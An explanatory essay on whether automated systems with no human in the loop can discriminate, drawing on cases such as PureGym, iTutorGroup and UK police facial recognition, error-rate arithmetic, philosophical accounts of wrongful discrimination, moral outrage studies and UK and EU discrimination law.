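# Discrimination by automated systems with no human in the loop, and what human involvement changes

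## What do "discriminate" and "in the loop" mean?

Software ranks job applications, unlocks doors, picks faces out of police databases and chooses the advertisements a person sees, and some weapons can select a target and fire. Sometimes a person approves each result, but often nobody does. When a system without that approval treats women, old people or Black people worse than others, people can disagree about whether it discriminated, because no one chose that treatment at the time. "Discriminate" also has a separate meaning in the ethics of war, where the issue is whether a weapon without an operator can tell a soldier from a civilian.

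A 2015 case shows the disagreement. Louise Selby, a paediatrician, could not get into the women's changing room at a PureGym in Cambridge because the chain's software assigned changing rooms by title and treated every "Dr" as male. No employee looked at Selby and turned her away. In Leisure Opportunities' *Pure Gym CEO*, the chief executive, Humphrey Cobbold, blamed a "software glitch" and denied any intention to be sexist, but added that "the buck stops with us".

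Those remarks don't fit together well. Under English law, the company could not have defended itself by blaming the glitch and arguing that nobody discriminated against women doctors because nobody chose to exclude them. *Algorithms, Apps & Artificial Intelligence*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, used this case to warn service providers that not knowing and not intending are irrelevant to liability. But liability under one statute is a narrower question than whether the system discriminated, which depends on what the word means.

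### Three senses of "discriminate"

"Discriminate", in its oldest and plainest sense, means to tell things apart. Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Wrongful Discrimination*, calls this generic discrimination and notes that there is nothing wrong with it. A less loaded name for it is "sorting". A program that puts cases into categories, such as spam or not spam, tumour or no tumour, is called a classifier, and every classifier discriminates in this sense. *Bias and Discrimination in AI* (2021) makes a similar point about "bias", which in the technical literature means a deviation from a standard. A program with no bias of that kind could not find differences between cases.

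The law of war uses a stricter idea, that attackers must direct their attacks only at fighters and military objects. Lawyers call this duty "distinction", and writers on just war often call it "discrimination", which is why calling a weapon "indiscriminate" condemns it. In this sense, a machine should discriminate well.

In politics and employment, "discrimination" usually means wrongful discrimination, which is treating people worse in a way that is morally objectionable and connected to their membership of a group, such as a sex, race or age group. Philosophers disagree about what makes it wrong, and Lippert-Rasmussen sorts their answers into those that appeal to harm, to disrespect and to unequal social relations.

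A system can do well in one of these senses and badly in another. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup, alleging that it had programmed its hiring software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. According to HR Dive, one applicant was rejected immediately, reapplied about a day later with only the date of birth changed to a more recent one, and was offered an interview. The company denied the allegations and paid $365,000 to settle. If the EEOC was right, the software applied its rule without error to more than 200 people, and the problem was the rule itself. At PureGym, by contrast, the software sorted badly, and identifying Selby's sex correctly would have removed the complaint.

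An anti-personnel mine that explodes under more than a set weight also sorts reliably. It fails the test of distinction completely because it can't tell a soldier from a farmer, but nobody would call it racially discriminatory. Conversely, a targeting system could spare civilians at a rate its army found acceptable and still make nearly all of its mistakes about men of one ethnic group.

An unequal result does not prove wrongful discrimination either. *Bias and Discrimination in AI* treats a hiring algorithm that favours young people as discriminatory only if the job does not justify the preference. Counting the young and old people hired cannot show whether it does. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea statistically in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*. They test decisions by both people and algorithms for "unjustified" disparities, such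 as an advantage for one group over similarly qualified members of another, regardless of intent.

### In, on and out of the loop

The loop terms developed in work on simulators and weapons and now apply to automated systems generally. A person is *in the loop* if they must approve each action before it happens, as when an officer must confirm a face match before an investigation proceeds. A person is *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while they watch and can intervene, as with a missile battery that fires unless its operator aborts. People are *out of the loop* if nobody takes part once the system is running, as with the changing-room door in Cambridge.

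Whether a person is in the loop depends on which action is meant. A police officer may be in the loop for an arrest but not for the earlier search, in which software alone puts someone's photograph on a list of possible suspects. So it helps to identify the *point of action*, the moment when an output takes effect on a person, and ask whether anyone had a say at that moment.

Even when no human is in the loop, people have already decided what the system is for, what data to train it on, what its labels mean, what confidence threshold it must meet before it acts, where to use it, and whether to use it at all.

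The goal people set for a system can be a source of discrimination. Deliveroo's "Frank" algorithm ranked the company's riders and allocated orders in Italy, and an Italian court found the ranking discriminatory because it ignored why a rider had missed work. *Counterfactual fairness* recounts evidence from the trial that the company already ran a "simulation" to spare riders any loss of points after an accident during working hours or a fault in the platform. The court said the platform can "take off the blindfold" when it wants, as quoted by Social Europe, and concluded that ignoring other reasons for absence was a design decision and not a technical limit.

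Training data can lead a system to discriminate even if nobody wrote a rule telling it to. Between 2022 and 2023 the campaign group Global Witness placed real job advertisements on Facebook in several countries. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs such as mechanic, and women 78.6% of the audience for jobs such as preschool teacher. Facebook's engineers chose to have its algorithm learn from what users click, but none of them need have thought that women shouldn't repair cars. In February 2025 the Dutch human rights institute found the skewed ad delivery to be indirect discrimination, which in law means a neutral practice that puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage.

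Labels are the categories that people attach to cases. PureGym's error was in a label, because someone let the title "Dr" stand in for "male". A feature that stands in for another is a *proxy*. Place of use matters because a system that works for one population may work badly for another. People also decide whether to deploy a system. Cobbold said that PureGym would keep its software supplier after the error, a choice that was defensible once the fault was fixed.

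### False positives, false negatives and thresholds

The remaining choice, how sure the system must be, needs some arithmetic. A *false positive* is a yes that should have been a no, and a *false negative*, or miss, is a no that should have been a yes. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of cases where the right answer was no. The false negative rate is the number of false negatives divided by the number of cases where the right answer was yes. Error rates by group are the same fractions calculated separately for each group.

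British police use facial recognition to compare a picture of an unknown person, such as one from a security camera, with about 19 million photographs taken in custody. The software gives each comparison a similarity score, and a threshold sets the lowest score that counts as a possible match. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers ran pictures of 401 volunteers against some 180,000 images. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches where that person was in the database. This is close to perfect sorting. But without a threshold, the software also returns candidates, all of them wrong, when the person isn't in the database.

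| Group in the search picture | False positives, threshold 0.8 | Misses, threshold 0.8 | Misses, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 4.0% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0.8% | 13.1% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.3% | 8.7% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 0.6% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 1.1% | 17.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.4% | 7.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.5% |

*Error rates from the National Physical Laboratory's test. At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false positives in any group.*

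At 0.8, a search for a Black woman who was not in the database produced a false candidate about one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for a White woman. Most of this gap doesn't show in the combined figure for Black people, because the rate for Black men was only 0.4%. At 0.9, there were no false positives for any group, but searches missed people who were in the database, and this happened more often for Black people than for White or Asian people. The volunteers' pictures were mostly good, so the rates for blurred camera stills could differ.

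The two errors also affect different people. A false positive harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect and usually belongs to the same group as the person in the picture. A miss may benefit a guilty person, but it can harm a missing person the police are trying to identify.

People set this threshold, and police chiefs in Britain changed it twice. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the following month. Although nobody approved any particular false match, the people who restored the lower threshold knew that it would produce more false matches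 and which groups would get most of them.

Each group's share of the errors also depends on whom the police search for. At a lower threshold of 0.7, with equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked wrong candidates and White men 4%. When the National Physical Laboratory kept the same software but reweighted the searches to match arrest figures, Black women's share fell to 9% and White men's rose to 29%.

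There is no single correct set of rates to aim for, so somebody has to choose which inequality between groups to accept. An invented example shows why. Two groups of 1,000 people take a test for a condition that 500 people have in the first group and 100 in the second. In both groups, the test wrongly flags 10% of the healthy people and misses 10% of the ill. It flags 500 people in the first group, of whom 450 are ill, and 180 in the second, of whom 90 are ill. The error rates are identical, yet a flag is correct 90% of the time in the first group and 50% of the time in the second. *Algorithmic fairness* concludes that groups can differ in selection rates, false positive rates or accuracy, that any such difference might plausibly count as unfair, and that no predictive algorithm can equalise them all.

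### When a person checks the output

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead someone to act on a wrong output, such as a false match, or to overlook something because the machine gave no warning. The opposite error, which researchers often call *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's advice without good reason. For example, a detective who has seen two false matches might reject a third that is correct. Telling overseers to be more sceptical may only replace the first error with the second. Overseers need to reject wrong outputs and keep right ones, and to avoid discrimination they need to do so equally well whoever the output is about.

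British police procedure relies on human review. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that the algorithm makes no decisions, that a trained user and an investigating officer must look at every potential match, and that policing is confident these practices protect the public from the algorithm's bias. But a year later, HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, reported in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a match through further enquiries. Not knowing a rule is different from automation bias, but the effect on a wrongly matched person may be the same. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that inspectors also found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology and took inappropriate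 action. It is unclear how often the checks fail. Wilding and Boffey note that by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but also that no one knows how many people the police questioned after a false match.

### Two claims to test

One argument in these disputes is that a machine has no prejudices and makes no choices, so an outcome that no person decided may be unfortunate but isn't discriminatory. The iTutorGroup case is easy to set against this argument because, on the EEOC's account, a person wrote the age limits into the software. Charlotte Burrows, then the EEOC's chair, said that the employer is still responsible "even when technology automates the discrimination". Facebook's job advertisements are a harder test because the pattern came from users' clicks, and there may have been no prejudiced decision to find.

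The other claim is that having a human present solves the problem. When Wilding and Boffey asked about the biased face searches, a Home Office spokesperson answered that there was "human involvement in every step of the process". Companies can use the same idea to shift responsibility. Derek Mobley, a Black applicant over 40, is suing Workday, whose software helps employers screen candidates, after dozens of rejections. Employment Law Worldview's *When Artificial Intelligence Discriminates* reports that Workday says employers make the final decision. Mobley replies that some of the rejections came within hours or minutes of applying, which suggests that the software made them.

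## Can there be wrongful discrimination when no one decides or intends it?

Some philosophers define discrimination in a way that supports the idea that a machine can't discriminate because it has no prejudices. On this view, discriminating against people means holding a trait such as their sex or race against them, that is, taking it as a reason to treat them worse. Only something with beliefs or attitudes can take anything as a reason, and a program that scores job applications has neither. If no person looked at the application, nobody held anything against the applicant, so nobody discriminated, though the result may still be unjust.

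The answer depends mostly on what it means to lose out "because of" a trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* distinguishes two readings. On the motivational reading, the trait must be among the discriminator's reasons. On the explanatory reading, the trait only has to help explain, causally, why the person ended up worse off. If a manager dismisses everyone under 5 feet 10 inches without thinking about sex, sex helps explain why more women than men lose their jobs, but it isn't one of the manager's reasons. A system with no mind can discriminate only on the explanatory reading.

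The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argues that the explanatory reading counts too many cases as discrimination. Under it, a state would discriminate against marginalised pupils if its failure to raise funding for middle schools left them worse off than privileged ones. The reading also treats hatred and animus as one cause among many, when most people think of them as the central case. It includes remote causes as well. If a landlord turns away a tenant because of the tenant's religion, which the tenant learned from grandparents, then the grandparents' teaching also explains the refusal, yet it would be odd to say that the landlord refused because of their teaching.

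Eidelson leaves open whether the dismissed women have a complaint. The law may have good reason to ban such rules to open up opportunities for subordinated groups. So the dispute is about whether being dismissed under a mindless rule is the same kind of wrong as being dismissed by an employer who dislikes women.

Someone might think that wrongful discrimination can happen even when no one decides on it or intends it. They could defend this view by denying that discrimination requires a mind, or they could look for the relevant mind among the people who built the system or chose to use it.

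### A hiring program and three designers

An invented case helps distinguish these answers. A software firm has 100 interview places and 200 equally qualified applicants, half of them women. A program scores the applications and sends out the invitations and rejections, and no person reads any of them. The program has no information about applicants' sex, but it deducts points for employment gaps of more than a year. More women than men have such a gap, because more women leave work to look after children. The gap doesn't predict how well a person will do the job. The program invites 60 men and 40 women. Ines, an engineer who took eighteen months off with a baby, is among those rejected.

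Three different designers could have produced this result:

- The *prejudiced* designer thinks women make bad engineers and added the penalty to keep them out without mentioning sex.
- The *careless* designer trained the program on the firm's old hiring decisions, which had counted gaps against people, and never compared the results for men and women. An afternoon's work would have shown the difference.
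- The *careful* designer used the best data available, in which gaps seemed to predict weaker work. The results for men and women matched, because recent layoffs had left as many men as women with a gap. Then the job market recovered in a way nobody could reasonably have predicted, and the penalty began to fall mainly on women.

Ines gets the same email each time.

### Accounts that look for a state of mind

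Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of direct discrimination requires no intention to discriminate, only that someone is treated worse because of the thought that they belong to a socially salient group, meaning one that matters across many kinds of social dealings. Holroyd (2015), in *Implicit Bias and Analyses of Discrimination*, objects that even this demands too much. In experiments, people who profess egalitarian values make different hiring recommendations depending on whether the name on a CV suggests a Black or a White candidate. The usual explanation is implicit bias, an automatic association that can influence a judgement without the person's agreement. These people discriminate even though the thought that a candidate is Black is not their reason for treating that candidate worse.

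Eidelson replies that a bias of this kind can still work as a tacit reason. But this makes conscious and unconscious discrimination the same sort of act, although people seem more responsible for the conscious sort. If Holroyd is right, the argument that discrimination needs a reason fails. But that helps very little with the case of machines, because an implicit bias is still in somebody's mind.

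According to Dinur's *Intentional and Unintentional Discrimination*, discrimination is intentional when the agent means to treat groups differently and acts on a reason that includes a discriminatory belief. A prison warden who gives two groups different clothes because their physical needs differ meets only the first condition and does nothing objectionable. A warden who does it because he thinks one group deserves humiliation meets both. In unintentional discrimination, a discriminatory belief or association causes the behaviour without serving as a reason for it, as when a police officer mistakes an object for a gun because a Black man is holding it. Dinur thinks intentional discrimination is worse because a person who acts on a belief endorses it. A shopkeeper who shouts a Roma customer out of her shop commits herself to the truth of her prejudices about Roma people, even if she absorbed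 them without ever examining them.

The prejudiced designer meets Dinur's two conditions, intending to favour men and doing so because of a belief about women. The designer made the decision months before the system acted on it and never thought about Ines in particular, but the belief still affected the outcome.

Whether the careless designer's case counts as discrimination on Dinur's account depends on what caused the carelessness. The designer may have seen that few women were getting through and found this unremarkable because of an unnoticed association between engineering and men. Then a discriminatory state of mind helped to cause the result, which counts as unintentional discrimination. But a designer who skips every check on every project may have no such association, and then Dinur's account doesn't cover the case. It doesn't cover the careful designer's case either, because that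 designer also has no discriminatory state of mind.

Accounts based on disrespect cover slightly more cases. Eidelson holds that people show disrespect when they fail to give someone's interests equal weight in deciding what to do, which includes failing to make an effort to find out what those interests are. Sophia Moreau applies a similar idea to neutral rules and compares the wrong to negligence. On that view, the careless designer wronged the women by saving an afternoon's work instead of giving their interests the attention they deserved. Cossette-Lefebvre's *When Do Unequal Results Amount to Wrongful Indirect Discrimination?* also ties the wrong to negligence, together with structural disadvantage. The careful designer gave the women's interests due weight, so that case involves no wrong on disrespect accounts.

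Whether Ines's rejection was wrong may depend on the beliefs of a designer she will never meet, strange as that may seem. T. M. Scanlon argued that people's reasons usually bear on how to judge them and not on whether their act was permissible, but he treats discrimination as an exception. Someone who saves a drowning man in the hope of a reward has still done a permissible thing. Without the exception, the designer's prejudice would reflect on the designer's character but have no bearing on whether the rejection was wrong. The exception is plausible, because even if an employer may be free to dismiss people for many reasons, it still seems wrong to dismiss a woman for being a woman.

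### Can the program's effects be enough?

The explanatory reading requires a way to tell when a trait explains a disadvantage. The usual test is to imagine the same situation without the trait, which here means asking whether Ines would have got an interview if she had been a man. An engineer could change her sex and run the application again, but the score would stay the same because the program has no field for sex. This proves very little, because although a man with the same gap would lose the same points, a man with Ines's qualifications would be less likely to have the gap. Lily Hu objects that choosing which facts to hold constant already requires a view about which facts belong to a person's sex, and the test can't supply that view.

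Software also makes it harder to tell direct discrimination from indirect, a distinction for which the law has its own tests. Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, calls the treatment direct if the program uses group membership as a variable, and indirect if it uses something that correlates with membership, as height does with sex. If every woman had a career gap and no man did, the penalty for gaps would apply to all the women and only them, even if the program had no record of anyone's sex. Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect*, argue that prominent cases of algorithmic discrimination belong to a third category.

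#### Demeaning people

Deborah Hellman holds that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, and that history and social context determine whether it does. Reinhardt's *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?* retells an example Hellman took from Nelson Mandela's autobiography. Under apartheid, Black prisoners in South Africa had to wear shorts while other prisoners wore long trousers. Shorts were practical in that climate, so the rule did no obvious material harm. But in British upper-class custom, small boys wore shorts and men did not, so the rule marked grown men as children, whatever the prison authorities intended and however the prisoners felt about it.

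Reinhardt thinks this suits algorithms well. Many people never learn how a program sorted them, so an account that depended on their feeling demeaned would not cover them. Learning programs can also develop unintended patterns of unequal treatment when harmless-looking proxies combine under new conditions. Reinhardt calls this "emergent discrimination", and the careful designer's program is an example.

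It is harder to say what the penalty expresses, because nobody outside the firm can see how many points an applicant loses for a career gap, whereas everyone in the prison could see the shorts. Hellman has a separate account of neutral criteria like this one. She argues that they are wrong when they compound an earlier injustice, by making a disadvantage that past discrimination caused the ground for another disadvantage. The penalty does this if women have more career gaps partly because employers used to push mothers out, but not if the gaps have nothing to do with past discrimination. Either way, the judgement is the same for all three designers. The careful designer's efforts are no defence, and the prejudiced designer's beliefs, if they stay secret, don't make the penalty any worse.

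Eidelson doubts that social meaning matters morally in itself. A tourist who repeats a slur without knowing what it means has broken a convention, but if nobody suffers and the tourist could not have known, it is hard to say what was wrong with repeating it. The careful designer is in much the same position. Andrea Sangiovanni answers that demeaning treatment does a harm of its own by making it harder for people to value who they are. Reinhardt instead uses Immanuel Kant's idea that everyone is owed respect, which explains why demeaning people is wrong in any culture. But respect is something that one party owes another, and this answer does not identify who failed to respect Ines.

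#### Harming people

On harm-based views, discrimination is wrong because it harms people. Lippert-Rasmussen's version gives extra weight to harm to people who are already badly off, and includes the disadvantage to a group that builds up from many small acts. Discrimination can be wrong in this way without a person deciding anything at the point of action. Thomsen, who develops a harm-based view for automated decisions, remarks that accounts based on the discriminator's mental state fit poorly with systems that have no mental states.

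Thomsen first argues that unequal rates between groups are not bad in themselves. A hospital program might correctly tell malignant tumours from benign ones for 99% of majority patients and 95% of minority patients. If nobody can improve the lower figure, the only way to equalise the two is to misdiagnose more of the majority, which helps no one. What matters is whether the errors harm people and whether anyone could have avoided them. If better training would help minority patients without making others worse off, the program harms them. If no alternative, including human doctors, would do better, Thomsen says the program arguably does not harm them in this way, even though they get more wrong diagnoses.

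Hiring is a harder case because the number of places is fixed. A hundred qualified people will miss out on an interview at Ines's firm whatever the program does. Dropping the penalty might make that group 50 women and 50 men, with ten women gaining a place and ten men losing one. Thomsen calls the resulting problem the "musical chairs" objection, which is that the program seems to do no extra harm if it only changes who loses.

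The reply is that the same rejection can harm some people more than others. For example, past discrimination may have left women in this trade with fewer other openings. And when unequal treatment becomes known, it can humiliate other members of the group, reinforce stereotypes and damage trust. This is often true, but not always. If the ten men would have suffered just as much and the public never heard about it, then on Thomsen's account there is nothing wrong with the split, even though a useless criterion produced it. Thomsen does allow for other kinds of wrong.

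The prejudiced designer creates the opposite difficulty. Suppose that Ines finds a better-paid job the following week and nobody discovers why the penalty existed. If no harm resulted, a strict harm-based view gives no grounds for condemning the designer, yet most people would still say the designer wronged her. Lippert-Rasmussen has replied that such cases reveal a bad character and not a wrong act. Giving up the judgment that she was wronged seems too much to sacrifice for a single explanation. It's easier to accept, as pluralists do, that discrimination can be wrong in more than one way.

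| What makes it wrong | Prejudiced designer | Careless designer | Careful designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on a discriminatory belief (Dinur's intentional kind) | Yes | No | No |
| A discriminatory state of mind as a cause (Dinur's unintentional kind) | Already intentional | Only if bias explains the carelessness | No |
| Disrespect, including negligence (Eidelson, Moreau) | Yes | Yes, on Moreau's view | No |
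| Demeaning people or compounding injustice (Hellman) | Depends on history and context | Same | Same |
| Harm (Thomsen) | Depends on the effects | Same | Same |

*What each account implies about the rejection of Ines.*

The argument that discrimination requires a mind therefore settles fewer cases than it first seems to. Even if the argument is correct, a prejudiced designer is still guilty, and a careless one may be too. The outcome depends on whether a mind is necessary only when the designer was careful.

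### Who is the discriminator?

#### The machine

Thomsen writes of automated systems that discriminate directly or indirectly, which makes the program itself the discriminator. This is a fine way to describe how the program affects groups. People already call laws, policies and height requirements discriminatory without supposing that they have minds. But on disrespect accounts, a scoring program can't have wronged Ines, because it has no deliberations in which it could have given her interests more weight. Naming the program also doesn't help if the point is to find someone who should have acted differently.

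#### The developer

This is the natural answer for the prejudiced designer and usually for the careless one. It works less well when a developer sells the same program to fifty firms. A penalty that affects men and women equally among one firm's applicants may exclude women at another, and the developer may never see either firm's results.

#### The deployer

Ines's firm chose the program, benefits from it and can count how many women it invites. This makes the firm the best candidate in many real cases, because evidence builds up even when the designer was careful. After a few rounds of inviting 60 men and 40 women, the firm can see the disparity if it looks. If it never counts, it has become careless, and if it counts and carries on, it has made a decision about women. British police chiefs made a similar decision when they restored a face-matching threshold after learning which groups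 would get most of the false matches.

It is less clear that a firm can have the attitudes that mental-state accounts require. Dinur leaves collective agents aside because they complicate the analysis. Negligence and harm are easier to apply to a firm, since they depend on what it could have checked and how its choices affected people.

#### No one

The remaining possibility is that the wrong lies in a practice or structure. Kassam and Marino's *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination* (2022) applies structural theories of racism to proxy discrimination, in which an algorithm has discriminatory effects without any information about sensitive characteristics. In Ines's case, the structure would include who stays at home with children, what employers assume about people who have done so, and how many firms use similar software. Locating the wrong in that structure explains why the careful designer's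 program can be objectionable on its first day, before anyone could have known its effects.

The weakness of structural answers is that they can excuse everyone. One firm's contribution to the position of women may be too small to make a difference, and some philosophers think that principles of justice apply only to a society's major institutions. But even if the firm is guilty of nothing, it has a reason to change the program because only it can, and Ines has a complaint if it refuses. No one is at fault for the harm the program does before anybody could have known about it. This is a small instance of what writers on autonomous weapons call a responsibility gap.

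### Do people judge algorithms more gently?

Psychologists have tested how much a discriminator's apparent motive matters to ordinary people. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies. They had more than 3,900 participants in total, according to the American Psychological Association's summary, *People less outraged by gender discrimination caused by algorithms* (2022). In most of the studies, participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women because either an algorithm or a human resources specialist rated women lower. The wording was otherwise nearly the same, so differences in the answers should come from whether a person or an algorithm did the rating.

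| Participants | Measure | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240, US | Perceived prejudice (0–100) | 54.0 | 72.4 |
| 804, US | Outrage at the discrimination (0–100) | 61.1 | 73.4 |
| 482, US | Outrage at the company (0–100) | 64.5 | 60.2 (not significant) |
| 241, US | Negative view of the company (0–100) | 54.4 | 59.7 |
| 206, Norwegian technology workers | Outrage (1–7) | 6.16 | 6.60 |
| 964, US and Canada | Outrage (1–7) | 5.52 | 5.85 |
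| 240 men, US and Canada | Company's liability for intentional discrimination (0–100) | 49.1 | 66.6 |

*Average ratings in seven of the eight studies by Bigman and colleagues. Participant numbers are for those who finished; the analyses left out people who failed attention checks.*

Participants were usually less outraged at the algorithm, a difference the researchers call the "algorithmic outrage deficit". It was modest, at 0.42 standard deviations in the study of 804 people, and participants were still far from indifferent. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for how prejudiced participants thought the rater was. In two of the studies, the researchers recruited more participants after the first batch showed no significant difference, which raises the risk of a chance finding. But they registered the additions in advance, and five replications,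 which included race and age discrimination, also found the deficit, with effects from 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations.

A company does not necessarily gain by blaming its software. Before they heard about any discrimination, participants were already more outraged at a company that screened people by algorithm (23.6) than at one that used a human screener (11.4). Hearing about discrimination then raised their outrage less for the company using the algorithm, and outrage at the two companies ended up about the same. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm favoured women than when a human did, scoring 41.9 against 50.8 on a scale of positive views.

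Ignorance about AI doesn't seem to explain the deficit, which was larger among the Norwegian workers who said they knew more about AI.

One study varied what participants were told about the company that made a discriminatory algorithm. Some read that the company was known for treating women badly, and others that women had founded it and that it paid both sexes equally. The women in the story lost the same jobs in both versions, but average outrage was 5.83 for the sexist company's algorithm and 4.96 for the egalitarian one's. Outrage at a human discriminator was about the same as at the sexist company's algorithm. This suggests that people consider the motives behind an algorithm when they judge its discrimination, although participants may simply have disliked the sexist company.

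The one study not in the table weakens the explanation a little. The researchers described the same algorithm either as a mathematical tool or as something like a person with tastes and opinions. Describing it as human-like raised perceived prejudice from 46.4 to 59.8, but outrage stayed at about 52. The researchers suggest that making a machine seem human also makes people more forgiving.

None of this shows that people are wrong to be less outraged, and Bigman and colleagues say they do not regard the deficit as irrational or a bias. To call it a mistake, we would first need to know how much outrage a mindless discriminator deserves. If discrimination is wrong because it is disrespectful, the participants were responding to a real difference, but if it is wrong because it does harm, they were too lenient, since the women lost just as much. The experiments hold the outcome fixed and measure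 the reaction, so they can't show which account is right.

These studies are still of some use to philosophers, who test theories of discrimination against ordinary intuitions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. In the smallest US study, participants agreed that the algorithm had discriminated, with an average score of 80 out of 100. This is limited evidence against the view that the ordinary word implies a mind, because two of the three statements behind the score described only different treatment by sex, which is closer to sorting than to wrongful discrimination. The same participants also gave the algorithm a middling score for prejudice, so they may not have been thinking of it as mindless.

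Participants read that the claim required proof of discriminatory intent, so a lower liability score for the algorithm may have been a sensible application of the rule. The researchers also chose only men for that study, because they wanted the views of people whom the discrimination did not affect. In a replication with 1,503 people in the UK, men were clearly less outraged by the algorithm than by the human, while the difference among women was borderline.

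## Does discrimination law require a human decision?

British and EU courts settled decades ago that someone can discriminate without intending to. They have ruled much less often on discrimination that no person carries out, because until recently there was nearly always a person who did, such as a manager who turned down an applicant or a cashier who charged a higher price.

### What a claimant must show and what a defendant may plead

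Britain's Equality Act 2010 and the EU's equality directives use nearly the same tests for discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as sex, race or age. The other person can be hypothetical, so a woman doesn't have to find a real man whom her employer treated better. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral "provision, criterion or practice" that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, without an adequate justification.

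A defendant facing a claim of direct discrimination can argue that it didn't treat the claimant worse than others, or that it did so for another reason, such as a missing qualification. It usually can't argue that the discrimination served a good purpose. The law allows narrow exceptions, such as for jobs that genuinely require a woman, and wider ones for age. In 2011 the EU Court of Justice stopped insurers from using sex to set premiums, even though sex helps to predict insurance claims (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, 2024).

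A defendant has a broader defence to an indirect claim than to a direct one. Even if a practice disadvantages women, the defendant can win if the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. According to *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (Kelly-Lyth, 2023), cutting costs is unlikely to be a sufficient aim, and an employer that could reasonably obtain a less biased and equally accurate system should use it.

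Lawyers disagree about how far an algorithm's accuracy can justify its use. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker expects that employers will often be able to justify an algorithm because it predicts better than people do. Kelly-Lyth replies with a hypothetical program that learns from a company's past successes to favour applicants who speak slowly, use active verbs and play certain sports. The applicants it picks are later promoted. But if the managers who promote them favour men, the program is only predicting the managers' bias, and a court could require the employer to explain why slow speech matters for the job.

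In the invented case of Ines, the engineer who lost points for a career gap, the firm would struggle to justify the penalty because gaps don't predict how well people do the job. She should win an indirect claim whichever designer wrote the program. If she could prove that the designer wanted to keep women out, she would have a direct claim too.

### A swimming pool in Eastleigh

The leading English case on motive began in 1985, when Mr James and his wife, both 61, went to a swimming pool run by Eastleigh Borough Council. The council let people in free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mrs James got in free and her husband paid 75p.

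The council wanted to help people living on pensions and had nothing against men, and the Court of Appeal accepted this as a good answer to the claim. In 1990 the House of Lords disagreed by three votes to two. The majority asked whether Mr James would have got in free but for his sex. A woman of 61 would have, so the council had discriminated directly, regardless of its motive.

*James v Eastleigh* doesn't quite cover a machine's decision, because councillors had chosen the rule. But nobody at the pool made a judgement about Mr James. The cashier applied a criterion to him much as a program would, and the judges did not look for prejudice in the cashier or the councillors. The sex difference came from the pension ages, which Parliament had set, not the council.

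### Can an algorithm discriminate directly?

Most legal writers on algorithms have relied on indirect discrimination. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022), in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that this approach is too narrow and that some common forms of algorithmic bias are direct discrimination. Classifying the bias as direct would usually remove the employer's chance to justify the system.

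Their argument builds on two kinds of direct discrimination in existing cases. In one, the criterion is inherently discriminatory. The EU Court of Justice treats a refusal to hire someone because she is pregnant as sex discrimination, whatever the employer thinks of women. An algorithm that scores applicants from girls' schools lower than those from boys' schools would fall into this category. In the other kind, which lawyers call subjective, the protected characteristic influences the decision-maker, consciously or not. Adams-Prassl and colleagues argue that an algorithm that learned from recruiters' biased choices to prefer men has the equivalent of an implicit bias, and that courts should treat it the same way.

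The claim about inherently discriminatory criteria is easier to accept. Kelly-Lyth gives the example of a paper form that tells the scorer to deduct five points from anyone who went to a girls' school. The employer is liable whatever the scorer was thinking, so it should still be liable if software deducts the points. The wording of the EU directives also supports the claim, because they state that there "shall be no direct or indirect discrimination" without specifying who must do the discriminating. Australian law, by contrast, requires a "person" to engage in the treatment, and one scholar there has suggested that a decision without human input might not qualify.

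The claim about learned bias is more doubtful. Judges developed the rules on subjective discrimination by asking what was going on in somebody's mind, and Weerts and colleagues, who include all three people who wrote the 2022 article, accept that the cases contain no clear test that could be applied to a machine. Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, hold a rival view, that direct discrimination requires the discriminator to regard the characteristic as a reason for the treatment. They were not writing specifically about algorithms, but a program doesn't regard anything as a reason, so on their view the claimant would have to find a person who treated the characteristic as one.

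In Britain, a manager's unconscious bias is already direct discrimination, so an employer can't defend it as justified. Treating a program's bias differently would give the employer a defence merely for automating. A practical objection is that denying this defence could punish an employer for improving things. A company that replaced biased managers with a program that still marks women down, but by less, couldn't plead that it chose the better option, though it had no such defence for its managers' bias either.

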